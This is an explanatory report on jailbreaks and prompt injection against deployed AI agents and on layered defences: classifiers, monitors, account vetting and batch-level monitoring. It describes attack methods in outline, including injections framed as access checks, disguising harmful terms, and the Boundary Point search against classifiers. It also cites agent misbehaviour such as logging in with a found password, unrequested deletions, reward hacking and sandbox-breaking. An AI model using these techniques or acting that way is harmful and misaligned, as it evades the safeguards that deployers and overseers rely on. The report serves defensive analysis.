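# Whether jailbreaks of deployed AI agents can be reliably prevented, and how companies should plan for an agent's failure

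## What is a jailbreak of an AI agent, and what would reliable prevention mean?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, by which a user gets an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards are measures that prevent, detect or limit harmful use of a model. They include training the model to refuse, and safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that check requests and answers. Early jailbreaks made chatbots produce forbidden text. Companies have since connected models to mailboxes, databases and programming tools, so a jailbreak can also lead to harmful actions.

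### The agent and its parts

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending messages or changing files. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into eight stages: parsing the request, retrieving information, reasoning, planning, choosing an action, carrying it out, observing the result and reviewing the output. Simple agents skip some of these stages, and an agent on a long task repeats the middle ones many times.

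An engineering firm might use an AI agent as an office assistant. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, and the company that trained and offers the model is the developer. An employee asks the assistant to total last month's supplier invoices. The model looks up a note from an earlier session about where invoices arrive, searches the mailbox, writes a short script to add up the amounts, runs it, finds that two invoices are in euros, corrects the script and replies with a figure. The model chose the steps, and its tools (mail search and a code interpreter) carried them out. The note came from the agent's memory, which persists between sessions. The firm's administrator had set the agent's permissions, which determine which mailboxes and folders the tools can reach.

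Permissions vary widely between deployments. Shahriar and colleagues grade autonomy from level 0 to level 3. A level 0 system only makes recommendations, a level 1 copilot assists a human operator, a level 2 agent waits for approval at critical points, and a level 3 agent plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The grade describes how much authority the system has, regardless of how capable the model is. The same model could draft a payment order at one firm and send it at another, so the same jailbreak would do very different damage at each.

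### Three routes to harm

The office assistant can do harm if its user jailbreaks it. An employee, or someone with an employee's stolen password, might word a request so that the assistant writes and runs a program that breaks into a competitor's network. The user is at fault, and the victim is usually outside the firm. The remedies are aimed at the user: safeguards that recognise the request, monitoring, and closing the account.

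In a prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker is someone other than the user. For example, a stranger sends the firm an email with hidden instructions, and when the assistant reads it during an ordinary task, it forwards a confidential contract to the stranger's address. The user and the firm are both victims, so closing the user's account would punish the wrong person. It helps to keep the text that an agent reads from steering what it does, and to restrict its actions after it has read something from an untrusted source.

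The last route involves no attacker. An employee asks the assistant to free some disk space, and it deletes the only copy of a project folder. Or it finds itself locked out of a system halfway through a task, finds a password in an old email and logs in without authorisation. A filter for malicious requests doesn't prevent these failures, because the requests were harmless. The firm needs tighter permissions, backups and testing, and the developer may need to correct the model's training. Both companies are responsible, though they may well dispute how much of the responsibility is theirs.

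Injection and jailbreak can overlap. In a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the channel an attack enters through from its objective. They count an injection as a jailbreak only when it bypasses an explicit safety policy. On that view, an email that makes the assistant write malware is both, while an email that diverts a permitted action, such as forwarding a file, is only an injection. Their usage is wider than the definition above, in which the user is the attacker, but the distinction is useful because a model that never breaks its safety policy can still send the contract to the wrong person.

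Developers and testers have begun to treat the routes separately. OpenAI's system card for its November 2026 models, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, distinguishes "malicious misuse by human actors" from "unauthorized, misaligned model behavior". A good result on one route need not carry over to another. OpenAI reported that jailbreak resistance had declined in GPT-6.2 Astra, and adjusted the model's refusals in response. Yet the same model had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task) in an independent tracker from the start-up Gray Swan, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Reward hacking is only one way a model can go wrong without an attacker, so the comparison is only suggestive.

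A chatbot can be judged by its answer alone, but an agent can do harm before its final reply. For example, it may run a harmful script at the fourth step and then end with a polite refusal. Mia and colleagues found in their experiments that the attack success rate measured on final responses can be low even when planning, memory and tool use were unsafe earlier in the run. A test that checks only the last message therefore undercounts jailbreaks of agents.

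### Breadth and depth

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unblock. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines a jailbreak as universal if the same added text gets prohibited responses to many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. The standard example is "Do Anything Now", a passage that users of the first ChatGPT could attach to almost any forbidden question. A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few prompts.

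Testers define a universal jailbreak in different ways, so a report that none was found means little unless the reader knows which definition they used. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a defence built on safety classifiers, red-teamers (people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses) receive eight harmful queries and look for one technique that works on all of them. An answer counts if it earns at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead calls a jailbreak universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of the misuse domains tested. A technique that worked on seven of eight queries would fail the first definition but meet the second if all eight belonged to one domain.

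The developer Anthropic adds a category below narrow, called minor. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes a jailbreak as minor if it only unblocks requests within this margin, narrow if it unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and universal if it unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered a reported bypass of its model Claude Fable 5 minor, but the US government thought it serious enough to impose export controls, which led the company to suspend the model in June 2026.

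There is disagreement about how dangerous a narrow jailbreak can be. Anthropic rates the harmful ones as typically low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk domains. The second view seems safer to plan on for an agent, because a jailbreak that only lets it run code outside the permitted folder may be all an attacker needs.

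The other dimension is depth, which CNAS divides into three grades. A single-turn jailbreak works within one request and one answer. A multi-turn jailbreak needs a conversation. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft's Crescendo technique starts with harmless questions and could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. A long agentic jailbreak has to keep the model working on a prohibited task through many steps of planning and tool use.

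A prohibited task can be easier to block when it takes more steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, safeguards check every step, and each step has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others. All 20 steps then pass about 12% of the time (0.9^20). A broad jailbreak weakens this protection, because a technique that gets past the check at one step will probably get past it at the next.

### Four standards of reliability

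People who ask whether jailbreaks can be "reliably" prevented may have any of these standards in mind:

- No bypass exists.
- Skilled attackers find no bypass in a stated number of hours.
- A bypass costs the attacker more than it is worth.
- A bypass happens, but its harm is contained.

The no-bypass standard is the strictest, and no developer is known to meet it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance is probably not possible for any provider at present. A single successful jailbreak is enough to fail the standard, and testing could not prove that a system meets it, because an untried attack might still work.

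A laboratory can measure whether a system meets an expert-hours standard. In January 2026, according to CNAS, Anthropic's defences went through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without yielding a universal jailbreak, though testers did find narrower ones. That figure applies only to the requests, attackers and methods in the test. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that companies have hardened their models against a subset of misuse requests, and that jailbreaking them for other requests may take about ten minutes. The time also varied between providers, from roughly 30 minutes to five hours. The hours are imprecise because the red-teamers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported their own development time.

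The cost standard compares what an attacker would pay for a jailbreak with what the attacker would gain from it. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the price at below $300 for two of the four models tested. The gain is harder to estimate because it depends on what else is available to the attacker. Anthropic illustrates this in its draft scale for jailbreak severity with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same output today gains an attacker nothing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

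Reuse and differences between attackers can both change the comparison. An attacker can develop a universal jailbreak once and use it many times, which lowers the effort per use, and once someone publishes it, the next attacker needs almost no effort. Attackers also differ in what they want, so the effort that deters a petty fraudster may be trivial for a state intelligence service.

Under the containment standard, the deployer assumes that the model will sometimes fail and limits the consequences. According to Kumari's summary, Microsoft advises deployers to assume that attackers can manipulate the model, to restrict what agents can do, and to require human approval for sensitive tasks. If the office assistant runs code only on an isolated machine with no network connection, for example, an injected script may run there without sending anything out. Containment works much better for actions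 than for information, because the deployer can't contain working instructions for an attack once a hostile user has read them.

So the standards do not suit every route to failure equally. When the danger is that a hostile user will obtain harmful knowledge, a defender has to rely on making the bypass slow and expensive. Containment is mainly useful against injection and the agent's own errors. Expert hours and attack costs are irrelevant when an agent errs with no attacker present.

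### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A small chance of success per attempt can become a large one overall. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent (the outcome of one has no bearing on the next), the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.01%, or one in 10,000, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. But software can make tens of thousands of attempts without much trouble, and the chance of at least one success is about 63% over 10,000 attempts and about 95% over 30,000.

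Now suppose that the developer closes an account after 20 attempts. Each account then succeeds about 0.2% of the time, so the attacker needs about 500 accounts on average. The model is no more robust, and the expected number of attempts is still 10,000. But accounts are harder to get than attempts, particularly if each requires a payment card or proof of identity. If the developer closes accounts after five attempts, the average rises to about 2,000 accounts. A defence can therefore meet the cost standard even though it fails the no-bypass standard.

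The rule has a downside for honest users. If the safeguard wrongly flags 1% of someone's harmless requests (false positives), they will collect 20 flags after about 2,000 requests. A busy employee using an agent could reach that number fairly soon.

The formula also helps in reading test results, because a success rate is almost useless without the number of attempts. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon by prompt injection 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If the attacks were independent, each would have about a 0.16% chance of success, and at least one of 1,000 attacks would succeed about 79% of the time.

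Independence is a strong assumption, though. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) ran each jailbreak prompt ten times and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Most prompts got the same score every time, but nearly one in five got scores as low as 0 and as high as 1. Repetition therefore helps an attacker a lot with some prompts and not at all with others. If one prompt in 100 works 1% of the time and the rest never work, the average success rate is still 0.01%. But an attacker who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 10,000 times has only a 1% chance of success, compared with 63% for one who tries 10,000 different prompts.

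Real attackers also learn from their failures, which raises *p*, and developers fix the weaknesses they notice, which lowers it. The figure of 500 accounts is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The same calculation applies to mistakes an agent makes without an attacker. If the office assistant has a 0.01% chance of a destructive mistake on each task, a firm that gives it 10,000 tasks a year has about a 63% chance of at least one such mistake that year. The firm can't prevent these mistakes by closing an attacker's account.

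## What defences stand between a user and a deployed agent?

Several safeguards apply to a request to a deployed agent, some before the model answers, some while it is answering and some days later. Developers call this defence in depth. Each safeguard lets some attacks through, but an attacker should have to get past all of them.

Someone at the engineering firm might ask the office assistant to write a program that breaks into the firm's own mail server, to find out whether a newly announced flaw affects it. A security specialist could have a good reason to ask this, but an intruder with a stolen password could type the same words.

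### Account checks

A developer can first restrict access based on who the user is. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is offered to approved customers. Organisations can apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which covers the November versions.

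OpenAI lets some accounts do more than others with the same model, GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that the first testers with full access to the model's cyber capabilities included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. Individuals can apply for an access level called Daybreak Blue, which requires them to verify their identity and turn on extra account security.

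This check makes a large difference to requests like the one about the mail server. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's completion rate rose from 2.4% with ordinary access to 92% with Daybreak Blue on tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit (a program showing that an attacker could use a flaw). Vetted users still face limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the arbitrary cyber requests in a separate test, even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also keeps monitoring vetted accounts, since an intruder could take one over.

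### Refusal training

The next obstacle is the model itself, which developers train to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that when staff find a weakness, they can change the reward models that score answers during training, or the deployed model's standing instructions. OpenAI also uses attacker models, such as GPT-Red, to write jailbreaks for use in training Astra. Some of the training takes place in simulated working environments, where the model has to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers.

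OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are for the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in use, so they don't show how often an attack on the complete product would succeed.

The comparison also favours Astra. The attacker models wrote these prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol was expected. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra hadn't simply memorised the attacker's methods. The prompts were fixed in advance, though, whereas a human attacker can change tactics after a refusal.

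Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak, as the decline in GPT-6.2 Astra showed. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September 2026, refused 79.8% of the same cyber attacks.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

A safety classifier can block a harmful answer even when the model would give one. Anthropic builds its Constitutional Classifiers from a "constitution" of written rules that define harmful and permissible content. A rule might permit questions about how chlorine disinfects drinking water but forbid questions about using it as a weapon. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used the rules to generate synthetic training examples, varied those examples to imitate different ways of asking, and added large pools of harmless text to reduce false positives. When a new threat appears, developers can rewrite the rules and generate new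 examples without waiting for real attacks.

The first system had two classifiers. One checked the user's request. The other, a streaming classifier, checked the answer as the model produced it and could cut it off partway through. The system used 23% more computing than the model alone and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

The two classifiers shared a weakness because neither checked the whole conversation. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question across harmless-looking pieces of computer code, or tell the model to call chemical ingredients "food flavorings" in its answer. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. A substitute term like "food flavorings" is much easier to recognise next to the instruction to use it. But this classifier cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair.

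The researchers then reduced the compute needed by using a cascade, in which a lightweight first check screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a check that uses more compute. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first check because they only lead to closer inspection.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token it computes a long list of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

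P(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one mid-sized model, the researchers estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single alarming word doesn't stop an answer.

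The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combined both scores, weighting the probe slightly more. The combination beat either check alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Pairing two separate classifiers helped less because they agreed with each other more.

The researchers compared four designs:

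| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious flaws per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The clearest gain is in computing, where the final design uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. The gain in refusals is less clear. The final refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the original system's 0.38%, but the older design's rate was already only 0.073% in this comparison, so the new architecture seems to explain only a small part of the drop.

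Red-teamers spent the 1,700 hours mentioned earlier on this final version. In about 198,000 attempts, they found no universal jailbreak and one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. A serious flaw was an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

The flaw counts are small, so luck may account for some of the improvement. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered three or four serious flaws instead of one. The test questions also all concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they provide no direct evidence about a request to break into a mail server.

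### Fable 5's categories and safety margin

Cybersecurity is harder to write rules for, because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Anthropic divides cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block all of it |
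| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

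The mail server request is in the high-risk category, so Fable 5 should block it even when the firm's own security specialist is asking. A request from the specialist for help installing the patch would count as benign.

Classifiers block some low-risk requests because of the safety margin. A classifier can't precisely separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so its developer has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic set this threshold low enough that a request must look very clearly safe to pass, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the effect of a minor jailbreak, which unlocks only the material inside it.

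After a block, Fable 5 passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The reasoning, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), is that Opus 4.8 cannot complete the high-risk requests. Honest users still get some help, and attackers are limited to what the weaker model can provide. This depends on Anthropic judging the weaker model's abilities correctly. The right fallback may also differ by subject. Fable 5.2 still sends cyber requests to Opus 4.8 but sends biology requests to the newer Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

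According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards at launch. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% in the classifier test, because a session can contain many requests and the launch safeguards covered more subjects.

### OpenAI's checks on Astra

OpenAI also uses a check that takes little compute, followed by one that takes more. A fast classifier first checks whether each conversation with Astra is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, identifies what kind of threat the answer might pose and blocks high-risk answers. For users outside the trusted access programme, it also blocks some work with legitimate uses, such as large-scale searches for software flaws.

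In higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor Astra's activations. If a classifier predicts harmful content, the system pauses its response to the user while a separate check examines the text. The response then either resumes or stops for good. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ.

OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter setting for users it considers higher-risk. In that setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally accept.

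OpenAI runs a misalignment monitor to catch agents that go wrong without a malicious user, which none of these checks is mainly meant to do. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. It can pause or end a conversation. But OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action beforehand. Limits on the agent's permissions are therefore still necessary.

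The protection also depends on how the deployer connects to the model. The monitor doesn't cover Astra in OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through the newer Responses interface, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the agent, because it can't link the separate requests into one conversation. A firm that builds its own assistant should check what the monitor can do in its setup before relying on it.

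### Later review and account closure

An attacker can split a harmful project into requests that all look innocent. Finding the pattern requires examining many conversations together, so the developer or the customer has to keep them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic introduced mandatory 30-day retention for all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic. *Behold Mythos!* adds that Anthropic uses the retained business data to counter malicious activity, not to train new models.

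Anthropic also has Claude assess each conversation for signs of harm just after it responds. The user doesn't see the assessment, and it doesn't block anything by itself. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5, this method found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures are measured against the expensive classifier's results, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both methods missed.

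Many companies don't want a supplier to keep copies of their conversations. In November 2026 Anthropic began testing an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as a way for customers with zero data retention to detect misuse spread over many requests. The conversations stay in customer-controlled storage, and automated monitoring looks for suspicious patterns. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi), the customer's security team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. The engineering firm would gain privacy this way but would need someone with the time and skill to read the transcripts.

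Before closing an account, OpenAI may add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, or invite the user to apply for trusted access. It usually suspends or bans accounts only in more serious cases. A company that serves many people through one account can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

Later review can also show what happened while another layer was missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic afterwards had a model search the affected conversations for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The filters could not have blocked misuse in these chats, however well they performed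 in tests, because they were off.

### The cost of false positives

Developers could in principle put strict classifiers on every kind of harm. The main obstacle is that harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The classifier catches 95 harmful requests and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 527 blocked requests is harmful.

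The general formula for the share of blocks that are correct is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. When *b* is tiny, better detection barely changes the result. A classifier that caught all 100 harmful requests would still block 50,000 harmless ones. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.05% would reduce the mistaken blocks to about 5,000.

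Whether 50,000 mistaken blocks are acceptable depends on the harm the classifier prevents. In this example, the developer blocks about 526 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That may be reasonable when the harmful request is for help with a biological weapon, but hardly when it is for an insulting poem. The mistakes also add up as the developer covers more subjects. Twenty classifiers that each independently flagged 0.5% of harmless requests would together block nearly 10% of them. So developers reserve their strictest classifiers for a few severe harms and rely more on refusal training for the rest.

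Filtering requests by subject first reduces the number wrongly blocked. If 1% of the 10 million requests concern biology, and all 100 harmful ones are among them, the strict classifier checks only 100,000 requests. At the same error rate, it would wrongly block about 500. But all of these would come from people asking about biology, and the real number would probably be higher, because a virologist's ordinary question looks more like a dangerous one than a question about invoices does.

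Tests of Astra show the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. On a set of biology questions, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests also rose, from about 1% to 4.7%.

False positives are more disruptive for agents, because a long task gives the classifiers many chances to flag something harmless. If a task involves 100 checks, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one interruption is about 39%. At 0.05% per check, it is about 5%. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might stop long-running tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

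This problem especially affects defenders. A specialist who can't get an exploit written may be unable to show that the mail server is vulnerable, and the firm may put off the repair while an attacker with another tool goes ahead. Developers also lose business. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

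Anthropic has since reduced the blocking. With Fable 5.1, in September 2026, it promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust. If so, much of the original blocking did little for safety, but outside attackers would need to test the company's claim.

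## How long do these defences hold against skilled attackers?

A defence can block every attack in a test and still fail within hours once a skilled attacker studies it. How well a test predicts such failures depends largely on whether the testers only replayed known attacks or also used adaptive ones, which an attacker designs or tunes against that defence.

### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

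The team used four kinds of attack, each of which repeatedly tries a prompt, scores the result and revises the prompt. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which wording changes will help. Reinforcement learning attacks train an attacker model by rewarding it when its prompts succeed. Search attacks generate many variations and keep the best. For human attacks, the team held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence they were given.

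Two of the defences were Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. A standard set of prepared injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the team's search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful injection presented the malicious action as an access check that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the user's request didn't help, because the injected step looked like part of that request.

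The researchers gave themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They also tested each defence separately. Their results therefore show that these defences fail the no-bypass standard, but give little indication of the resources needed to attack a layered commercial product.

### Why fixed attack lists mislead

Many developers test a defence on a list of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. But a defence tuned to block the listed attacks may be no better at stopping new ones. RPO, another of the 12 defences, adds to the model's instructions a protective passage tuned on previously generated attacks. Attacks that used reinforcement learning still broke it 98% of the time.

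An average over a list of attacks can also hide the few that work. Suppose a defence blocks 990 of 1,000 attacks. The attack success rate is only 1%, but an attacker with the same list can try them all and keep the ten that work.

Adaptive attacks also succeed far more often than fixed ones against recent commercial models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or wrapping it in a role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A tree search, in which an attacker model rewrites its prompts based on the target's replies and continues with the most promising versions, succeeded in 8.5% and 5.0% of attempts, respectively. Franco heads the security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial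 Intelligence, which built the testing software.

Part of this difference arises because Franco counts a tree search as one attempt even though it can involve many prompts, while an attempt with a fixed disguise involves only one. Still, the attacker often didn't have to persist for long, since just over half of the successful tree searches against Fable 5 succeeded at the first of three steps.

### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

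Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers initially did much better against human attackers than the published defences had. In a seven-day challenge with a prize of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking an early version. Four got harmful answers to all eight test questions, but only one had a fully universal jailbreak.

In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK's AISI published an automated attack that broke a later version (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*). They couldn't see inside the system and learned only whether the classifier had flagged each query.

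Their program searches for a passage of text that stops the classifier from flagging a harmful question placed after it. A strong classifier flags almost every early attempt, so its decisions don't show whether a change to the passage has helped. The researchers therefore started with easier targets and gradually made them harder. They also concentrated on borderline cases, where a small improvement can change the classifier's decision.

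The program succeeded against both systems that the researchers chose, and the resulting text also worked on questions that it had not seen during the search:

| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model protected | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| Version attacked | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Queries used | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of queries | $330 | $210 |
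| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 tries per question, on average | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many specific technical details an answer contained, so they aren't attack success rates. The averages also leave out empty responses. With basic follow-up prompting, the average against Anthropic's system rose to 68%. The two columns can't be compared directly because the researchers used different questions for each company.

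The attack defeats only the classifier. The researchers added a simple, known jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals. They also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and an ordinary customer would probably have lost access long before the search finished.

The $330 covers only the queries. Developing the method took months, and according to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. If reproducing it took four 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour, the labour would cost $16,000, nearly 50 times as much as the queries. But an attacker would pay for most of that work only once, and could then use the program against other classifiers.

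### Monitoring across many requests

Better classifiers may slow this kind of attack, but Davies and colleagues doubt that any defence examining one exchange at a time can fully prevent it. They recommend batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests.

The attack is conspicuous at that level because it works by comparing the queries a classifier blocks with those it lets through, so some of its queries have to be flagged. If the classifier flags one query in ten, a search with 660,000 queries produces 66,000 flags. An honest customer who sent as many requests would get about 330 at the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reported for its newer classifiers.

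A developer could use that difference by closing any account with 20 flags in its last 1,000 requests. The attacker would average 100 flags per 1,000 requests, and the honest customer one every 2,000. Unlike a limit on total flags, this rule doesn't penalise honest customers for making many requests.

The attacker can respond by spreading the search over many accounts. If each account lasts for 20 flags, the search needs about 3,300 accounts. The developer then has to link these accounts, perhaps by noticing that they all send nearly identical text. This is harder when a deployer sends many users' requests through one account without identifiers for each user.

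Monitoring also has to catch the attacker before the search is finished, because afterwards the attacker can use the resulting text on new questions without producing a stream of flags. A later review of stored conversations might still find the text, since it looks like a string of random words. Anthropic and OpenAI had developed measures against this attack when AISI published it, and were still working with the institute to test them.

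### AISI's tests of released models

AISI also tests companies' safeguards before and around a model's release, and the companies use its reports to fix weaknesses. In April 2026 its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

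The next model, GPT-5.6, was no better at resisting jailbreaks. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long agentic tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers too poor to be useful, but these seemed to leave its skill intact.

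OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them before release, but AISI still expected further red-teaming to find similar methods. Fixing a known jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the next one will take longer to find.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 concludes that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". But CNAS, citing the same card, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to multi-turn agentic work within days. This jailbreak was separate from the bypass that Amazon researchers reported around the time of release.

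Both statements can be true. CNAS doesn't call AISI's jailbreak universal, so it may have worked on only some prohibited tasks. AISI's testers also have years of practice, and most criminals may be unable to do what takes these testers days. But a state intelligence service could hire people of similar skill, so a company that worries about such attackers should plan on its defences lasting only days.

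CNAS links the speed of these results to Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it says has made jailbreaks easier to find. But CNAS doesn't show that AISI used the method on GPT-5.5 or Fable 5. AISI's testers have other techniques and may have become quicker at using them.

### Evidence of improvement

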